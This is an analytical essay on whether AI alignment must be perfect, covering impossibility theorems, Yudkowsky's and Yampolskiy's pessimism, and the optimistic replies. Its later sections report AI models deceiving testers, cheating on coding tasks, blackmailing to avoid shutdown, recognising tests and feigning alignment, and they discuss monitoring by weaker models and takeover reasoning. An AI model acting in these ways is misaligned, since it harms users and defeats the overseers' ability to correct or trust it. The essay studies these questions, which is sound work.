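# Perfect or good-enough AI alignment, and what impossibility theorems rule out

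## What exact and approximate alignment mean

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave as people want. Most work on it is engineering, in which developers train models on human feedback and test the result. A smaller group of researchers studies what anyone could guarantee about such a system. Several of them have published impossibility theorems, which are proofs that some precisely stated version of the problem has no solution.

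In April 2026, King's College London announced a paper by the computer scientist Hector Zenil and colleagues in *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), saying that perfect alignment is "mathematically impossible". ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* added "and Why That Might Be Fine" to its headline. Zenil's group recommends accepting some misalignment and letting varied AI systems keep one another in check. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, starts from a similar theorem but is much more pessimistic. Berlinski's *Is the AI control problem insoluble?* quotes him as expecting safer AI at best, never 100 percent safe AI, and as calling that insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake.

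The OpEdNews opinion piece *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* presents both reactions. People use banking software even though nobody has an explicit guarantee that it works as advertised. But if an AI system meets 500 independent situations and has a 1 in 500 chance of disaster in each, the chance of at least one disaster is above 60%. Both camps can accept the same theorem about perfection. They disagree about how good an imperfect system has to be, which the theorem does not address.

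### What a system can be aligned to

The *alignment target* is whatever one compares the system's behaviour with. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished five candidates, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists as instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.

Perfect alignment requires different actions depending on whether an AI is aligned to a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Suppose a woman tells a booking assistant to buy the cheapest Friday flight to Oslo. An assistant aligned to her instructions buys a ticket with two changes that lands after midnight, and anyone can check the purchase against her words. She intended to reach a wedding that evening, so an assistant aligned to her intentions buys the cheapest flight that arrives in time. If she had seen all the options, she would have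 preferred to pay forty euros more for a direct flight. If she has been ill, staying at home may be in her interests, whatever she would choose. She and her friends may also disagree about the values at stake, such as whether people should take short flights at all.

Programmers noticed the gap between instruction and intention long ago. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on an old Lisp computer called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which guessed what the user had wanted after a faulty command and was right surprisingly often. Press accounts tend to treat different alignment targets as one. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) defines alignment as behaviour that matches human intentions, values and goals together. When these conflict, as they do in the Oslo case, no system can match all of them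 exactly.

The choice also determines whether failure can be tested. Intentions cannot be observed directly, and Großmann points out that people can reconstruct them after the event, so that almost any harmful result turns out to have been "unintended". He proposes fixing the target in advance. The computer scientist Conitzer raises a different problem in a set of imagined memoirs about humans aligned with ants. The humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, and an epidemic spreads that the humans could have checked if they had made the effort to learn about the world. This may count as a success if the target is the ants' wishes, but plainly not if it is their interests.

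A *proxy* is the measurable objective that developers optimise in place of the real target, such as a score that predicts which answer a human rater would prefer. A system can have a tiny error on the proxy and a large one on the target. *Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. It can itself be a target, and it matters most to those who expect the first attempt at any other target to contain mistakes.

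### Exact, bounded and probabilistic alignment

*Exact alignment* means that a system's behaviour matches a fixed target on every input. *Bounded alignment* allows departures from the target up to a stated size or severity. *Probabilistic alignment* allows departures of any size, as long as they occur with at most a stated small probability.

Let x be an input and L(x) be the loss, a number that measures how badly the system's behaviour on x departs from what the target requires. The loss is zero when the behaviour matches the target and positive otherwise.

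- Exact: L(x) = 0 for every x.
- Bounded: L(x) ≤ ε for every x.
- Probabilistic: Pr[L(x) > 0] ≤ ε for x drawn from a stated distribution, with confidence at least 1 − δ in the claim.

The *tolerance*, ε, is the largest acceptable error or failure rate. It is an amount of loss in the bounded definition and a rate in the probabilistic one. The *failure of the guarantee*, δ, is the probability that the claim "the error is within ε" is wrong. The claim can be wrong because testers see only a sample. If a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still exceed 1 in 1,000. But if it did, the chance of finding no failures would have been less than 5%, so the tester can claim ε = 0.001 with δ = 0.05.

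A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose two programs pay refunds for a shop. The target is the shop's written refund policy, and the loss is the amount overpaid. The shop tolerates either an overpayment of up to €5 on any request or an overpayment of any size on 1 request in 1,000.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | €2 on every request | €50,000 on 1 request in 10,000 |
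| Exact | fails | fails |
| Bounded (at most €5 on any request) | passes | fails |
| Probabilistic (errs on at most 1 in 1,000) | fails | passes |
| Average loss per request | €2 | €5 |

Most shopkeepers would choose A, although it is never right. The probabilistic definition rejects A only because it counts every departure from the target as a failure, however trivial. We can fix this by counting only losses above some severity s and requiring Pr[L(x) > s] ≤ ε. If s is very high, the definition covers only *catastrophic misalignment*, meaning departures severe enough to cause irreversible, large-scale harm. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) also uses irreversibility as the test, calling an outcome catastrophic for a system when the system can no longer return to its preferred states.

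Program B's failure rate also describes only ordinary customers. If an unusual phrase in the request triggers the fault and one customer discovers the phrase, that customer's requests will then fail every time, even though the program hasn't changed. An *average-case guarantee* covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and it no longer applies when the inputs come from a different one. A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every input, including one chosen by an adversary. The exact and bounded definitions are worst-case, and the probabilistic definition is average-case. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat safety as a search for worst-case guarantees and model it as a game against an ideal adversary.

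Random testing is also a poor way to find faults like B's. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that when the task space is large, finite samples systematically under-cover rare states with high loss. It concludes that overseers should concentrate on the safety-critical parts of the space instead of spreading their effort evenly. In the shop, that means first testing requests that could lead to large payments.

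The distinction helps in assessing a popular argument for pessimism. *AI Alignment Is Impossible*, an essay in Persuasion, points out that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of training examples. Developers who punish bad behaviour hope to teach "Don't do bad things", but the system may learn "Don't get caught" instead. The argument is sound against a worst-case guarantee drawn from training data alone. A statistical test, however, can work without identifying the rule the system learned, provided the test inputs resemble those met in use. The essay's own example breaks that condition, because a system that behaves well only while humans can punish it would pass every supervised test and fail afterwards. The worry therefore survives, but it is about whether test inputs resemble those met in use, and counting the rules that fit the data adds little to it.

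### When the target is human judgement

Many statements of the alignment problem take human judgement as the target, but human judges often disagree with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a model on human rankings of its answers. The raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and those in a separate group about 77%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports 81% agreement between people who compared two chatbot answers, excluding ties.

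These rates set a minimum error. When two raters pick different answers, a system that must pick one disagrees with at least one of them. If the raters agree on 73% of cases, the system's rates of disagreement with each rater must add up to at least 27 percentage points, an average of at least 13.5% per rater. Improving the model cannot lower this minimum, because it comes from disagreement between the raters.

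"Exact conformity to human judgement" therefore has no single referent. It could mean conformity to one named person, to the majority of a named panel, or to what the panel would say after discussion. Each of these is definite enough to test, though a system that matches the majority perfectly still overrules the minority on every split vote. (Arrow's theorem, a result about combining rankings, limits what any voting rule can do here.)

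Some writers think alignment faces a more fundamental problem than noisy ratings. *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (Vinding, 2018) argues that there is no single set of human values and that even one person's preferences cannot be put into a machine with any precision. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that human values are irreducibly plural and share no common measure, and concludes that optimising towards any formal statement of values cannot by itself produce robust alignment. Großmann adds that the values to align with change over time, partly because AI systems change the norms by which people later judge them. He also reports Gabriel and Keeling's counterproposal to align systems with principles that a fair process produces instead of looking for the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but thinks it shifts the difficulty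 to defining a fair process.

How much this matters depends on the tolerance. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, an exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, includes the reply that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides and human survival is not a dilemma. This seems right, though limited. People who disagree about which of two summaries is better may still agree on whether an assistant may delete a hospital's records. Disagreement among judges rules out exact alignment to all of them, but a target that covers only severe harms is much less disputed.

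Russell is not optimistic about meeting such a target. OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Afterward, The Information published an interview with Russell under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem has assumptions, a quantifier and a conclusion. For example, *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes standard assumptions from complexity and learning theory, and also assumes an open-ended or unbounded range of inputs. The quantifier covers all systems of a given type and the full range of inputs. The paper concludes that deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for simple feedforward networks, meaning no known method is fast on all cases, and undecidable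 for architectures that can run any program, meaning no method is right on all cases.

Readers most often misread the quantifier. "No procedure works for all systems" is compatible with procedures that work for very many. OpEdNews illustrates this with the oldest result of the kind, Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. A program that prints the digits of 10 divided by 2 obviously stops, and one that prints the digits of 10 divided by 3 does not. We can know both facts despite Turing's proof. The conclusion needs the same care, because a proof that nobody can certify every aligned system does not show that no aligned system exists.

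Brcic and Yampolskiy surveyed several dozen such results and sorted them by mechanism into five kinds.

- **Deduction.** These theorems limit certainty about facts, usually through self-reference. Turing's result belongs here, and so does Rice's theorem, which extends it to other properties of what programs do.
- **Indistinguishability.** Different causes produce the same observations, so no amount of data can separate them. The survey puts limits on deducing people's preferences in this group.
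- **Induction.** A finite experience fits too many models. Under the "no free lunch" theorems all learning methods perform equally well when every possible problem is equally likely; if the problems have more structure, some methods do better.
- **Trade-offs.** No option is best on every criterion at once. Conitzer (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, supplies a recent case: an AI that gives public advice cannot help a defender without facing a trade-off, since an attacker can read the advice too.
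- **Intractability.** An answer exists, but finding it takes more time or memory than anyone has.

The survey concludes that deductive impossibilities rule out "100%-guarantees" for security. This is a narrower finding than the headlines suggest, since ruling out a 100% guarantee does not by itself rule out one of 99.9%. The survey also warns that some theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions. Its main table lists the uncontrollability of AI, the result closest to Yampolskiy's case, as proved without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions".

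For each theorem, one can ask what still holds after giving up exactness in a particular place. *Relaxing the behaviour* means allowing the system to err within a tolerance. Route planning shows how much this can help. According to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *8 квадрильйонів років на перевірку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), the fastest computer would need 8 quadrillion years to try every route through 30 cities, while delivery firms take seconds to find routes within a few percent of the best.

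*Relaxing the check* means allowing the test or proof procedure to abstain or sometimes be wrong. This doesn't make the system safer, and the relaxed check can be useless, since a checker that returns "don't know" for every system never makes a mistake. Its usefulness depends on how often it gives a definite answer and for which systems.

*Relaxing the scope* means asking for alignment only in a restricted class of systems or situations. Großmann argues that alignment is unsolvable in general but accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. At a forum in Seoul, Yampolskiy likewise urged developers to build narrow tools for specific problems, such as protein folding (Viet Nam News, *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks*, 2026). He argued that a narrow system usually fails within its own task, while a general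 agent can fail in many more ways.

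## The view that alignment must be nearly perfect

Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky both hold that an AI system could be very nearly aligned and still kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. Both men worry mainly about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task. Their arguments differ, so an objection to one often does not apply to the other.

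### Yampolskiy's argument from perpetual safety

Yampolskiy grants that research can make AI safer. His pessimism comes from how long a superintelligence would have to stay safe. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can lower the chance that an AI system fails.
2. They cannot lower that chance to zero.
3. A superintelligence would go on making decisions indefinitely, so even a tiny chance of failure would get unlimited opportunities.
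4. One bad enough failure would cause human extinction, and no one would remain to correct it.
5. A superintelligence must therefore never fail in this way, and measures that only reduce the risk postpone the disaster.

Alignment differs from ordinary engineering because a failure could cause extinction, leaving nobody to learn from it. Aviation became safe because investigators looked for the causes of crashes and airlines repaired the rest of their fleets.

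The claim that the risk can't reach zero draws partly on impossibility theorems. These limit what anyone can certify, but they don't show that every system will eventually fail. Yampolskiy can also point out that large programs have nearly always contained bugs. That is good evidence, though it comes from past software and doesn't prove that every possible system will have bugs.

The argument also depends on the risk persisting. A constant risk of 1% a year makes disaster almost certain in the long run, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that disaster ever happens stays below 2%. A defender could reply that there is no particular reason to expect a system that keeps learning and meeting new situations to become steadily safer. This may be right, but it depends on how such systems develop, which no theorem about perfection settles.

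### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky's best-known argument, from *Value is Fragile* (2009, now on the site Read the Sequences), concerns a system's goals. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. These morals include "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines an immensely powerful mind whose goals include almost everything people value, except their dislike of repetition. He expects it to find one highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time. As an illustration, suppose the mind scores the best possible day at 100 and the next best at 99. Most people would take the 99 on the second day for a change, but the mind gains nothing from a change, so it picks the 100 every time.

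This generalises only if some values are irreplaceable. Suppose the worth of a future depends on ten components, each scored from 0 to 1. If worth is their average, losing one component lowers it by at most 0.1, but if worth is their product, losing one reduces it to zero. Yudkowsky claims that worth behaves like a product for some components, though he adds that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he says he would put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list.

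Two further examples in *Value is Fragile* remove other components of human value. One mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels forever that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The other makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether the second mind is possible.

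Yudkowsky rejects the objection that a superintelligence would notice that endless repetition is pointless. He argues that finding repetition pointless is exactly the value this mind lacks. Evolution happened to give humans a taste for novelty for its own sake. Most possible optimisers, he thinks, would explore only while exploring helped them find better options, and would then repeat the best one they had found. Nothing in such a system would restore the missing value.

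He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, so he is not asking for a future that looks human. But he argues that such a galaxy would only come about if something that valued variety and experience worked to produce it.

The argument assumes that one system's goals decide the future. A reader in the comment thread *What is human morals and metamorals?* agreed that relentless optimisation of an imprecise goal would probably make the universe dull, but added that a system can optimise one goal relentlessly only if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

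### Grace's reply

*But exactly how complex and fragile?*, a post by Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, raises two substantial objections to the argument, though Grace presents it as an account of her own confusions.

Grace's first objection is about how a machine would acquire values. Yudkowsky's examples resemble someone writing down a description of the good and forgetting an item, which Grace compares to describing a face by hand and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system that has studied many faces produces something much closer to a real one, even though its idea of a face is slightly off. She expects that a system could likewise learn what human flourishing looks like from many scenarios. Its errors would be small distortions, and she doubts that these would destroy nearly all the value in the universe. She adds that even a handwritten description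 might come fairly close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

Her other objection is that the danger of imperfect alignment depends on whether people have time to correct the AI. If an AI takes over the world suddenly and keeps its values forever, she agrees that imperfect alignment is a big problem. If AI instead becomes a large part of the world's systems while people can still modify and replace it, the outcome turns on how fast its influence grows compared with how fast people correct it. The world already contains many agents whose aims depart from broad human values, such as corporations and political movements, and law and social pressure push back against them. Grace finds this situation fairly alarming too, but she doesn't think it obvious that imperfectly aligned AI would be worse. By the time people lost the ability to correct it, the AI might be aligned well enough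 to produce a wonderful future, though not the best possible one.

The comparison with faces is strong evidence against one part of Yudkowsky's case, because it makes a system look much less likely to leave out a major value entirely than it did in 2009. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a system optimises hard for what it has learned. A program that draws a typical face stays close to its examples, but one that searches for the highest-scoring "face" may end up far from all of them. A commenter on Grace's post makes this objection and expects any maximiser to find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality. There are theorems on when optimising a proxy goes wrong in this way. A system can also model people's values accurately without acting on them, as a con artist does.

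Grace's point about correction is harder to answer. It makes the fragility claim conditional: a small error in an AI's goals is disastrous if the AI becomes powerful enough to impose those goals before anyone can fix the error. *Value is Fragile* gives no reason to think this will happen, so pessimists need a separate argument for it.

### Why caring a little would not be enough

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement includes *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which addresses many readers' hope that an AI might "care" about people a little, meaning that their welfare is a small part of what it steers towards. If it spent a billionth of the universe's resources on them, they would have vastly more than the Earth.

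The supplement first objects to treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour in today's conditions. Some of those motives would lead to very different actions once the AI had more options.

It then distinguishes two meanings of "caring a little". The AI could have all human values but give them a low weight, so that people get a small but good share. Or it could have only fragments of those values, such as something like curiosity or an urge to conserve. The hopeful story depends on the first meaning, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect at most the second. They also think that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still eliminate mosquitoes that kill children. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might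 edit humanity to suit its other preferences.

Even an AI that prefers "free people getting what they want" could act on that preference in very different ways. It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and say they expect the real outcome to be stranger.

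Soares's earlier essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that horses survived, even after they stopped being economically useful, because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having people around in the same way would be safe, but he calls building one a big alignment problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

All this shows that a small amount of caring could go badly in many ways, but not how likely that is. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses aircraft to illustrate the difference. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were aiming for flight. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people could align a superintelligence in principle, but that rushing to build one with present methods is unlikely to succeed. The disagreement is therefore about how well developers can aim for alignment, and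 counting the ways they could fail does little to resolve it.

### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky lists his reasons for expecting disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. One reason is that developers can't count on being able to correct their mistakes. He accepts that they can learn a great deal from the failures of weaker systems, but argues that at some point they will run a system capable of killing everyone if its goals are wrong. If this "first critical try", as he calls it, fails, no one will survive to learn from the failure.

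Developers must therefore make a system safe in dangerous conditions by training it in harmless ones. Yudkowsky thinks some problems will appear only once systems have considerable ability. For example, a system might learn to look aligned in order to deceive its developers. Without better information, he guesses that this problem would emerge about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, so around half of them would first appear after systems had started to hide their behaviour.

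Researchers can try to create, early and in a laboratory, the problems that would otherwise appear late. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps, provided they foresee which problems will come, create them, and find solutions that still work on the more powerful system. He doubts that they will do all three.

He also does not think developers can avoid the critical try by building only weak systems. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop another company from building a dangerous AI six months later. He expects that five more actors would gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first.

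The argument that alignment must work on the first critical try is the strongest part of the pessimists' case, because it doesn't depend on an infinite future or a precise theory of value. It assumes that there is a fairly sharp boundary between survivable and unsurvivable failures, and that safety on one side does not carry over to the other. *AGI Ruin* mostly asserts these assumptions rather than demonstrating them. If AI abilities grow gradually, people could learn much of what they need to know from a series of serious but limited accidents.

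How well safe behaviour carries over is also partly an empirical question. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of the 2025 book, accepts that alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. But it cites two grounds for some comfort: the degree of alignment that developers have achieved in current systems, and the more general success of machine learning on inputs unlike its training data. Yudkowsky would reply that none of those systems had yet crossed the boundary.

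### What Yudkowsky asks for

Yudkowsky says at the start of *AGI Ruin* that he is not asking for perfect alignment, though readers often think he demands it and despairs because nobody can supply it. He does not ask for proofs, total agreement with human values or certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He would accept a powerful AGI that did some great and useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

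By the definitions in the previous section, this is a probabilistic standard with an extremely loose tolerance. The severity threshold s is a billion deaths, ε is 0.5, and the probability covers the whole deployment rather than a single input. Yudkowsky thinks that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to anything better, and that a team that managed this could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort.

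The loose standard is compatible with the fragility of value because it applies to the outcome, while fragility concerns how accurate an AI's goals must be to produce that outcome. Similarly, an archer may be content to hit the target half the time, even though every hit takes great precision.

In a footnote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers wouldn't need to list every human desire and give each the right weight. Developers might instead build an AI whose goal is to do what people mean, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider hard and out of reach for present methods, but possible in principle. They think corrigibility matters more, meaning that the AI lets people modify it when they discover a mistake. In the supplement's main text, they also say they don't expect the future without novelty to happen, because engineers who could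 give an AI every good value except novelty would almost surely be able to stop it from acting before they had finished.

MIRI's essay also says that none of the difficulties makes alignment impossible in principle. Yudkowsky writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compares the situation to the history of neural networks. For decades, most researchers used a complicated function called the sigmoid inside each artificial neuron, although a much simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero works far better. He thinks alignment may have simple solutions too, but he doesn't expect anyone to find them in time.

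Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore doesn't rest on the theorems against exact alignment. If someone proved that none of them mattered once a small tolerance was allowed, his argument would be unaffected, but Yampolskiy's would lose some of its support, because the theorems are among his reasons for saying that the risk can never reach zero.

### What the view needs to be true

Nobody in this debate thinks that every small error is fatal. The case for near-perfection depends on small errors having at least one of these features:

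- Something seeks them out. The fragility argument needs an AI that pushes its goals to the extreme, where a slight mistake in them matters most. An AI that stayed close to familiar behaviour would give the same mistake much less room.
- They compound. Yampolskiy needs the risk to persist for as long as the system runs. The growth of AI influence could also magnify an early error, if it outpaced correction as Grace describes.
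- Nobody can undo them. Both Yampolskiy's argument and the first critical try depend on this. It is also what gives the other two features their force, since people who can still switch off or retrain a system can interrupt a search that is going wrong and repair an error before it grows.

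## The view that bounded or probabilistic alignment is enough

Many researchers expect AI systems to be imperfectly aligned but think people can still be safe. Some think most misalignment is mild. Others rely on developers to find each model's faults and fix them in the next one. A narrower position is that an AI need not share human values at all, as long as it doesn't seize power. A more formal one is that developers should prove a numerical limit on a system's risk before they use it.

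Relying on correction is a different standard from requiring a proof first. A model that often misbehaves in small ways, which its developers notice and fix, might meet the first standard but would not meet the second.

### Imperfect but not catastrophic

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that a superintelligence based on anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. The philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed the book in 2025. He accused Yudkowsky and Soares of starting from the claim that training will leave an AI's goals somewhat different from what its developers intended, and sliding into the claim that the AI would kill or disempower people if it could. MacAskill thinks current AIs are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned, so the first claim can be true while the second is false.

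If s in the earlier notation is the loss from a global catastrophe, then finding that L(x) > 0 on many inputs is only weak evidence that L(x) > s on any of them. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users often departs from its target, but its flattery is only weak evidence that it would help with a coup.

MacAskill also argues that people might live safely alongside a superintelligence with badly wrong goals, if it avoided risks and kept its promises. Suppose an AI that cares only about making paperclips values having all the world's resources at 100, 1% of them at 95 and none at 0. People offer it 1% in return for peace. If a takeover would succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave the AI with nothing, the attempt is worth 90 on average, so the AI does better by accepting the deal.

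Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, defends their book in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He agrees that alignment doesn't need to be perfect, but objects that AIs find new and better options as they become more capable. In the paperclip example, the AI should break the deal once a takeover is more than 95% likely to succeed. Keeping the deal is also risky for the AI, because people might build another AI that threatens it. Bensinger doubts that an AI would value keeping promises for its own sake, and thinks it would have no other reason to keep them once it could take over.

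He also quotes a recent comment by Yudkowsky that changes what the dispute is about. Yudkowsky says the book puts little weight on his old argument about the fragility of value, because he no longer expects developers to come close enough to build an AI that cares about love, novelty and honour but lacks music. He instead expects goals that look roughly right in training but are far off from the start, so that the AI's most preferred outcome elsewhere is nowhere near what the developers hoped for.

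This is a good answer to the charge of sliding between claims because it gives a separate reason to expect catastrophe, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bensinger points to safety training that breaks down when users switch to Portuguese, which shows that some fixes are shallow, but not that there is a drive to take over beneath them.

MacAskill thinks the book neglects the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People would first align a system slightly weaker than AGI, then use it to help align the next, and so on. Bensinger replies with a story about a ruler who gives his general one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but tests of the general while he is too weak to stage a coup still aren't a reliable guide to what he will do once he can.

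In a comment on Bensinger's post, MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and said his own published range was 1–10%. He wants governments and developers to try many measures at once, including ways to slow AI progress when it is fastest. Bensinger had written that present alignment work was insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, and another commenter asked how anyone could be confident that it was sufficient. Both questions are fair, but the book's near-certainty of extinction requires good grounds for confidence that the work is insufficient, while a case for caution requires only that nobody can be confident it is sufficient. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book's thesis depends on open questions, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

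### Failing, learning and correcting

Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try assumes that one failure will eventually be fatal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso disagreeing: "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next.

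The most detailed evidence for this is in Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had been nervous in early 2025. Developers were using much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and the resulting models were behaving badly. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. Most of the models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

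Anthropic measures such behaviour with an automated audit. One AI model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. Another model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Anthropic also added some examples, training prompts and artificial reward data aimed at reducing harmful behaviour by models that act on their own. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later models.

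A model might score well because it recognises the test. Leike's team found and removed a dataset that made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the model became less aware of tests and less misaligned. He concludes that test awareness explains little of the progress. That is reasonable evidence, although the company is grading its own models with other models, and Leike calls the measure very imperfect.

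Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, draws a stronger conclusion, though he says he is not fully convinced of it. He argues that models already follow their developers' intentions, and that apparent exceptions are often misunderstandings. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader under heavy pressure to make money used an illegal tip. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model inferred that its managers wanted this but did not want to say so. He cites a finding that the rate of such conduct fell close to 0% under strong instructions against it and rose close to 100% under strong instructions in favour. This supports his reading, but it also shows that alignment to intentions guarantees little, since the intentions may be a dishonest manager's.

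Garriga-Alonso also describes work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a detector to recognise lying from a model's internal activity and then penalised the model whenever the detector fired. The rate of lies fell from 25% to 5%. He was surprised that the model didn't learn to evade the detector. Whether 5% is good enough depends on what the remaining lies are about, which the rate doesn't measure.

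Both researchers expect aligned models to help align their successors. Some go further and claim that a corrigible system would help repair its own faults. Leike argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, so they don't have to align a superintelligence directly.

A commenter on his post objects that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do all the research, they may share a blind spot, with no independent group to find it. The errors would also be hard to isolate, because a model makes small judgements at every stage, such as which results to plot.

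How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If two checks each miss 1 dangerous fault in 1,000 and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 in a million. If they always miss the same faults, together they still miss 1 in 1,000.

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer, the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using trusted, weaker models to monitor stronger ones.

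Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) rightly cautions that nobody has a scientific way to calculate such odds, so the estimate is best read as a report that one well-informed person has become much less worried. It would also meet the loose standard that Yudkowsky set in *AGI Ruin*. But Transformer notes that even a 5% chance of extinction is higher than some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics. It also reports Stuart Russell's view that AI systems need to become "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

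Transformer's main counter-argument is that the hardest part of alignment hasn't begun, and Leike agrees. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model would be like raising its score on an exam that nobody can read or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on supervising hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) grants that most current language models are pretty well aligned. The two sides largely agree about present models but disagree about how far the good results will carry over to future ones.

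The deception that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports both sides. It shows that progress isn't steady everywhere, but OpenAI detected it in testing before release, and correction depends on catching problems in time.

### Safety without shared values

An AI can be safe without wanting what people want. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the danger into two premises. Superintelligent AIs might become able to disempower humanity permanently and against its will, and they might be motivated to do it. He concentrates on the second, and needs an AI's motivations to keep it from seeking power illegitimately on the inputs it will actually receive.

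We can compare this with sharing human values exactly. Let a(x) be the AI's action in situation x, T(x) the set of available actions that would be an illegitimate seizure of power, and D the set of situations the AI will actually encounter.

- Shared values: for every possible x, a(x) is an action that human values rank highest.
- No illegitimate power-seeking: for every x in D, a(x) is not in T(x).

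If an AI has 1,000 possible actions and three of them would seize power, Carlsmith's standard permits the other 997, while exact agreement with human values usually permits only one or a few. In most situations, such as helping someone cook dinner, none of the AI's possible actions would seize power, so the standard permits all of them. An AI could meet the standard even if it preferred chess problems to music, flattered people and gave mediocre career advice.

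The relaxation greatly weakens the fragility argument. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind without boredom ruins the future by imposing its goals on everyone. If that mind never takes the power to do so, its missing value does little harm to anyone else.

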